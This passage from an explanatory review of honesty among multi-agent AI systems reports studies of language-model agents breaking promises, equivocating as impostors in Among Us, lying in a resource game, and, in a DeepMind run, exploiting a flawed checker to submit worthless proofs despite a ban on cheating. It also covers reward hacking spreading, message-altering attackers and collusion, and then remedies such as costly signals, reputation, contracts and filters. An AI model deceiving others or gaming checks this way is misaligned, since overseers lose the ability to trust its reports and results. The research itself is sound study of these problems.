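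In another case, Qwen3-30B wrote that it should keep its promise to catch no fish and that zero was the best choice, then caught five. Conversely, a model asked for a brief reason may leave out its announcement even if the announcement influenced it. Some companies also filter the reasoning text they release. The figure of 54 per cent for cases without acknowledgement therefore describes what the models wrote, which may not reflect what affected their choices.

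### Vague talk in a game of hidden roles

An agent that announces a single move has little room to be vague, but in open conversation it can mislead others without saying anything they could later prove false. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this in a text version of the game Among Us. Most players are crewmates with tasks to complete. One or more are impostors, who secretly kill crewmates and win if there are as many impostors as crewmates left. When a player finds a body or calls a meeting, everyone talks and then votes on whom to eject.

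The researchers ran 1,100 games with four to eight players, all using Llama 3.2. Another model, Gemini, classified what the players said in meetings. Of the statements it labelled deceptive, 91.2 per cent were equivocations, meaning vague or evasive remarks such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened". Only 2.2 per cent were false statements and 0.7 per cent concealed a relevant fact. Gemini could not classify the rest.

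These shares probably overstate how much the agents used vagueness to deceive. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who had no secret role to protect, so the classifier may have picked up the model's general vagueness. It may have missed some concealment too, since omissions are hard to spot. Gemini's labels matched human judgments on 86 per cent of a sample of 50 statements, but two human judges agreed with each other on only 73 per cent.

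Deception did not reliably help impostors win, and neither equivocation, concealment nor false statements predicted who won. The number of impostors and the crew's success in turning discussion into ejections mattered much more. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But these games also tend to have more meetings, and therefore more talk of every kind.

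Llama 3.2 is a weak model by late-2026 standards, so a stronger one might lie more effectively. The study is also better evidence of how agents mislead than of whether they choose to, because the rules gave impostors a reason to deceive.

### Announced attacks and permission to lie

Announcements can affect a group even if agents do not always honour them. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents run by GPT-5-mini compete for up to 40 turns. In each turn, an agent chose what to produce and whether to attack a neighbour. Industry and armies used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that green production could restore the biosphere, to see how they would behave with a mistaken belief about their world.

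In some runs, agents could announce whom they would attack next. The biosphere ran out in 7 per cent of these runs, compared with 40 per cent of runs without announcements, even though the average number of attacks per run rose from 303 to 334. These percentages would fit 60 runs with announcements and 15 without, so the 40 per cent may represent only six runs. With announcements alone, and no permission to lie, the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 26 to 40 per cent, but the share of agents that survived fell from 65 to 26 per cent.

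The researchers then added a line to the prompt that allowed agents to lie, though agents had already made false announcements without it. Permission to lie mainly increased bluffing and diversion rather than direct backstabbing. It also raised the share of agents that survived from 26 to 40 per cent and the share of the biosphere left from 40 to 46 per cent.

It is unclear why permission to lie helped. Agents may have become more wary of one another's announcements, or the extra line may have changed their play in some other way. False announcements were not always lies, because agents announced their attacks a turn in advance, and an announcement counted as false even if the agent changed its target because circumstances had changed.

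### How the prompt shapes the result

Adding one line about lying changed how GPT-5-mini played. Bhandary and colleagues report that another line, stating how much of the biosphere remained, reduced both damage to the biosphere and the rate of lying. Prompt wording probably also affected cooperation in El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt.

In both studies, Shi and colleagues told agents to maximise their payout but did not tell them that promises mattered. A model that follows these instructions has a reason to break any promise that would lower its payout. The games are also textbook examples, so the models were probably trained on standard advice about how to play them. The researchers did not vary the instructions in either study, for example by asking agents to keep their word or by describing the other players as colleagues. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent would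 behave when negotiating for a company with instructions to protect a long-term relationship.

### Cheats and whistleblowers in a research team

However, a rule in the prompt does not guarantee honesty. A Google DeepMind case study led by Davide Paglieri and posted in September 2026 describes one failure, as the technology site tbreak reports. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers asked 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, send direct messages and read a shared library, where the system automatically published every accepted proof.

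The agents' prompt included a ban on cheating and a warning that any attempt would be detected. The agents had proved 37 of the conjectures when one of them found a flaw in the program that checked their answers. Other agents found that agent's false proofs in the library and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, agents had submitted worthless solutions to all 34 remaining problems, and the program had accepted them.

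Nine per cent of the agents cheated readily, and another 5 per cent did so after first refusing. One of the agents that had first refused reasoned that the warning "now appears to be a bluff", because others had cheated without consequences. Agents that worked honestly also risked losing a problem to a faster agent, since the first accepted answer closed it to everyone else.

Agents can also start cheating without an example to copy. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, and some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. The study's design suggests that large teams or failing teammates might explain this.

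In the DeepMind run, 62 per cent of the agents never noticed the cheating, while 24 per cent objected to it. One checked the library and told three others that the proofs contained no real mathematics. Another confirmed that the flaw could be exploited, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board and filed a bug report. Nobody had asked the agents to police one another, though one guessed that the task was a test of their behaviour. The cheating spread through shared channels, which also allowed agents to discover it and warn others. Some complained through a channel they believed led to the organisers, but nobody read the complaints until the run was over.

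## What keeps messages honest?

The warning in the DeepMind agents' prompt lost its effect once some of them had seen others cheat without consequences. An instruction to be honest has the same weakness if nothing happens to an agent that ignores it. Designers can instead lower the reward for sending false messages, bind a sender to a reporting rule, or let agents remember who misled them. Receivers can also discount messages that look wrong.

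### Prices that only false senders refuse to pay

Suppose agents ask a scheduler for priority, and being believed raises any agent's payoff by 2. Each request must include a detailed plan of the job. An agent with an urgent job already has most of the plan, so writing it lowers its payoff by 1. An agent without an urgent job has to invent the plan, which lowers its payoff by 3. The first agent gains 1 overall by asking, while the second would lose 1 and so stays silent. The scheduler can therefore believe every request.

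Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, developed this idea to explain why employers value schooling. For a signal to separate the two kinds of sender,

cost to truthful senders < benefit of being believed < cost to false senders

Here that is 1 < 2 < 3. A flat price per message cannot meet this condition, because it costs both kinds of sender the same:

| Cost of a request | Truthful agent's gain | False agent's gain | Who asks |
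|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if true, 3 if false | 1 | −1 | Only truthful agents |
| 1 for everyone | 1 | 1 | Both |
| 3 for everyone | −1 | −1 | Neither |

The charges that designers use to reduce traffic therefore do not make messages more honest by themselves. A flat charge can encourage honesty if truthful senders gain more than dishonest ones from being believed. If priority were worth 4 to agents with urgent jobs and 2 to other agents, a charge of 3 to request it would deter only the agents without urgent jobs.

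A designer can also use a fine to make false messages cost more than true ones. Suppose every request costs 1 and the scheduler discovers a quarter of the false ones. A fine of F raises the average cost of a false request to 1 + F/4, which exceeds the benefit of 2 if F is more than 4. The fine must be larger if the scheduler can check less often.

Honest senders also bear costs under this system. In Spence's example, less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. An amount of schooling y costs a less able worker y and an able worker y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with schooling of at least y\*, and 1 to everyone else. Any y\* between 1 and 2 separates the groups, so employers learn the same thing wherever y\* falls in that range. But an able worker keeps 2 − 0.55 = 1.45 when y\* is 1.1 and only 1.05 when it is 1.9.

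If half the workers are able and nobody can signal, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. Both groups are then better off than with schooling.

The difference in cost can also disappear. A language model can invent a detailed plan almost as easily as it can describe a real one. If a false plan costs 1 instead of 3, both kinds of agent send a plan, and the scheduler can't use it to tell them apart.

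### Binding the sender to a rule

A sender can also gain trust by giving up the freedom to lie. In Bayesian persuasion, before the sender knows the facts, it commits to a rule for gathering and reporting information, and the receiver knows the rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wins convictions in 60 per cent of cases, although only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

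The prosecutor can't get more than 60 per cent of defendants convicted, because the judge's beliefs must average out to the true rate of guilt, which is 30 per cent. She convicts only if she thinks guilt is at least 50 per cent likely, so at least half of the defendants she convicts must be guilty. If she convicts a share c of all defendants, c/2 can be no more than 0.3, so c can be no more than 0.6. The prosecutor's investigation reaches this limit.

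The prosecutor needs the commitment because if he could say "guilty" whatever he found, the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. But a sender that never lies can still leave the receiver no better off. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she correctly convicts 30 defendants and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right in 70.

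In cheap talk, closer interests allow more informative messages, but here they can have the opposite effect. If the judge would convict at a 30 per cent chance of guilt, the prosecutor could win every case without investigating.

Kamenica and Gentzkow point to several settings where commitment is realistic. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol patients. The sender may even be free to hide results, as long as it cannot fake them and the receiver knows which investigation it ran, because the receiver can then treat a missing result as bad news, as buyers do when a seller withholds a report.

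The sender also needs to know what the receiver believes beforehand. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the judge convicts 40 per cent of defendants. If she convicts whenever guilt is at least 50 per cent likely, the true rate of guilt could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent. If the prosecutor designs his investigation for a rate of 30 per cent but the judge knows that it is 29, a flagged defendant is only about 49 per cent likely to be guilty, so she acquits everyone.

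### Training a sender to be worth following

Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this theory to agents that learn. They dropped the assumption that the sender announces a rule and keeps to it. Instead, they trained the sender to satisfy "obedience constraints", which require that the receiver does at least as well by following a recommendation as by doing anything else:

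sum of P(s) × φ(a | s) × [u(s, a) − u(s, a′)] over all states s ≥ 0

P(s) is the probability of state s, φ(a | s) is how often the sender recommends action a in that state, u is the receiver's reward, and a′ is any alternative action.

One test was the game with the professor and the recruiter, in which a third of the students are strong. The recruiter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from every hire. If the professor recommends every strong student and a share x of the weak ones, the constraint for "hire" becomes 1/3 − 2x/3 ≥ 0. The professor can therefore recommend at most half of the weak students.

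Different training methods led to different outcomes. The table gives the theoretical reward per student for each:

| Training method | Outcome | Professor | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Recruiter ignores the letters | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL, which trains the sender to help the receiver | Honest letters | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with obedience constraints | Half of the weak students also get recommendations | 0.67 | 0 |

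The constraints thus restored communication, but only the professor benefited. Lin and colleagues found that requiring a positive gain for the receiver made the sender more honest. For example, if the recruiter had to gain at least 0.1 per student, the professor could recommend at most 35 per cent of the weak students.

Learning agents also needed a looser form of the constraints. Early in training, a sender's messages are mostly random, and a receiver that gets bad orders soon learns to ignore them. Lin and colleagues therefore let the sender describe the situation instead of naming an action, and required only that the receiver do at least as well by responding to the actual message as by responding to a different one. The sender's training also accounted for how each message changes the receiver's choice, which mattered in a second game where the sender guided a receiver around a grid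 and the two wanted different apples.

The method assumes that the sender can see or estimate the receiver's policy and observations during training, which is easy in a simulation but harder between rival firms. A patient receiver may also ignore the sender's messages for a while to force more honesty later. The recruiter, for example, could reject every student, even when following the professor's letters would not hurt.

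### When agents will meet again

A sender that expects to deal with the same receiver again can lose future trust by lying. Suppose a false report gives the sender a one-time gain of 3, while being trusted gives it 1 in every later round. If each round has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, the sender can expect four more rounds. A lie that ends the receiver's trust then gains 3 but loses an expected 4, so the sender does better by being honest. If the chance is 70 per cent, the expected loss falls to about 2.3 and the sender does better by lying. Lying is also better at 80 per cent if the receiver discovers only half of all lies, because the expected loss is then 2.

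Bhandary and colleagues tested a form of reputation in their game of 20 agents sharing a biosphere. In some runs, each agent saw a summary of how often its neighbours had done what they announced. Among runs with announcements, the biosphere ran out in 13 per cent of those without this record and in none of those with it. With the record, more of the biosphere remained and more agents survived, whether or not the prompt permitted lying.

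But the record left the overall rate of false announcements largely unchanged. Agents made false announcements 44 per cent of the time without permission to lie and 65 per cent with it. The record did reduce "backstabbing", in which an agent promises peace and then attacks, but this never made up more than about 2 per cent of announcements. Most false announcements were threats that agents did not carry out or attacks on a different target from the one they had named. Neighbours may have had little reason to punish an agent for announcing an attack that never came.

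The effect on survival is also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 30 runs with the record and 30 without, so the fall from 13 per cent to zero may reflect a difference of only four runs. Telling agents how much of the biosphere remained did not clearly improve honesty either. According to the paper's introduction, lying decreased, but the detailed results show a roughly constant rate of 65 to 70 per cent.

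### What sustains cooperation among language models?

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with other ways to sustain cooperation in *CoopEval*. They measured what agents did rather than whether their messages were true, but the same incentives affect whether an agent keeps a promise. They had six model versions, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate, and told each model to maximise its own points.

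In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone acts selfishly and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulated process of selection, in which models that earned more became more common:

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated game with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners each round, with their recent records | 0.32 | Not tested |
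| New partners each round, with their records and those of their past partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, even though agents could see how their new partners had behaved. In theory, full cooperation is possible under all these arrangements, given enough information and a high enough chance of further rounds, but so is everyone acting selfishly.

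Reputation may have worked poorly because the models did not reward good behaviour. With changing partners, they cooperated less with an agent that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, so an agent gained little by building a good record. They did punish bad behaviour, acting selfishly 80 to 100 per cent of the time towards agents that had just acted selfishly. More detailed records did not help, though the difference between the two versions is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

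Contracts worked better because they changed the payoffs directly. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2, defecting against a cooperator brings 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

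A similar contract could make an agent that breaks a promise pay anyone it misled. Making a promise would then cost more for an agent that breaks it than for one that keeps it, as Spence's condition requires. However, something outside the conversation has to enforce the contract, as with the binding proposals that helped Cao and colleagues' negotiators.

A mediator reduces the need for promises by letting agents delegate their actions to it, knowing its plan in advance. For example, it might cooperate for both agents if both delegate, but defect for an agent that delegates alone. Neither agent then has to trust the other's announcement, though both have to trust the mediator. Agents in the study proposed and voted on their own mediators and contracts, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Two of the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate when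 a mediator was available.

These arrangements can also help agents cooperate against outsiders. Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion, which would include sellers using a contract to keep their prices high.

### Receivers that check what they hear

A receiver that cannot change the sender's incentives can still decide how far to trust a message. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, built a filter for this purpose. They first trained teams that shared a reward, then trained an attacker to lower that reward as much as possible by altering one member's messages. That member otherwise behaved normally, so its teammates could not identify it from its actions.

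The filter combines a detector that estimates which messages are false with a second network that tries to reconstruct what an honest sender would have said. In two versions of a hunting game, the attack reduced the team's reward by 40 and 33 per cent, and the filter brought it back close to its original level. In a simple traffic game, the success rate fell from 99.9 to 87.2 per cent under attack and recovered to 96.4 per cent with the filter. When Xue and colleagues disabled either part of the filter, the teams' performance recovered poorly.

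The filter was much less effective against an attacker that could adapt. When the researchers froze the filter and trained the attacker again, the hunting team's reward fell by about 30 per cent in one version and about 20 per cent in the other. They then trained filters against a growing collection of attackers, each having learned to exploit the earlier filters. Across six tests, this raised the defended teams' scores by about 2 to 11 per cent compared with training against a single attacker.

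A filter also risks discarding useful messages. Suppose 10 messages in 100 are false. Acting on an honest message gains the receiver 2, and acting on a false one loses it 8. A receiver that trusts everything gains 90 × 2 − 10 × 8 = 100. Now add a filter that catches nine of the ten false messages:

| Honest messages discarded | Honest messages kept | Receiver's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 172 |
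| 10% | 81 | 154 |
| 40% | 54 | 100 |

If the filter discards 40 per cent of honest messages, using it is no better than trusting every message, even though it catches almost every lie. Xue and colleagues reduced this danger by training the second network to leave honest messages unchanged, so that the detector's mistakes would do less harm. Their scores combine the harm from missed lies with the harm from altered honest messages, so they do not show the size of each.

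Training the filter also required labels showing which messages were false, and the original versions of those messages. A simulation can supply both, but a company receiving offers from other firms' agents usually cannot get both.

Language-model agents can compare a message with other evidence. Wan and colleagues' ReGround, for example, checks statements against sources it treats as reliable. This check may still reject a true statement if only one agent has evidence for it, and in a hidden profile the group most needs the facts that only one agent holds.

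### Choosing among the remedies

The remedies depend on different kinds of information, so a designer's choice may be limited by what anyone can observe:

| Remedy | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Costly signals | A cost that is higher for false messages | Honest senders pay too, and faking may become cheap |
| Binding reporting rules | A rule that the receiver knows and someone enforces | The sender chooses a rule that reveals little |
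| Reputation | Lasting identities and records of what senders said and did | Agents ignore good records or lie where nobody checks |
| Contracts | An enforcer that can observe a breach | Agents mislead in ways the contract does not cover |
| Filters | Examples of false messages or independent evidence | New kinds of lie get through, and honest messages get lost |

A scheduler can see afterwards how much computing time a job used, so it can fine agents for requested time they left idle, or trust them less in future. An agent might waste the extra time to hide its exaggeration, though. The salvage robot that hears "east wing empty" has more trouble detecting a lie, because if it believes the message, it won't search the wing. Unless someone else checks, the lie may go undiscovered, and then neither a fine nor a damaged reputation can deter the sender.
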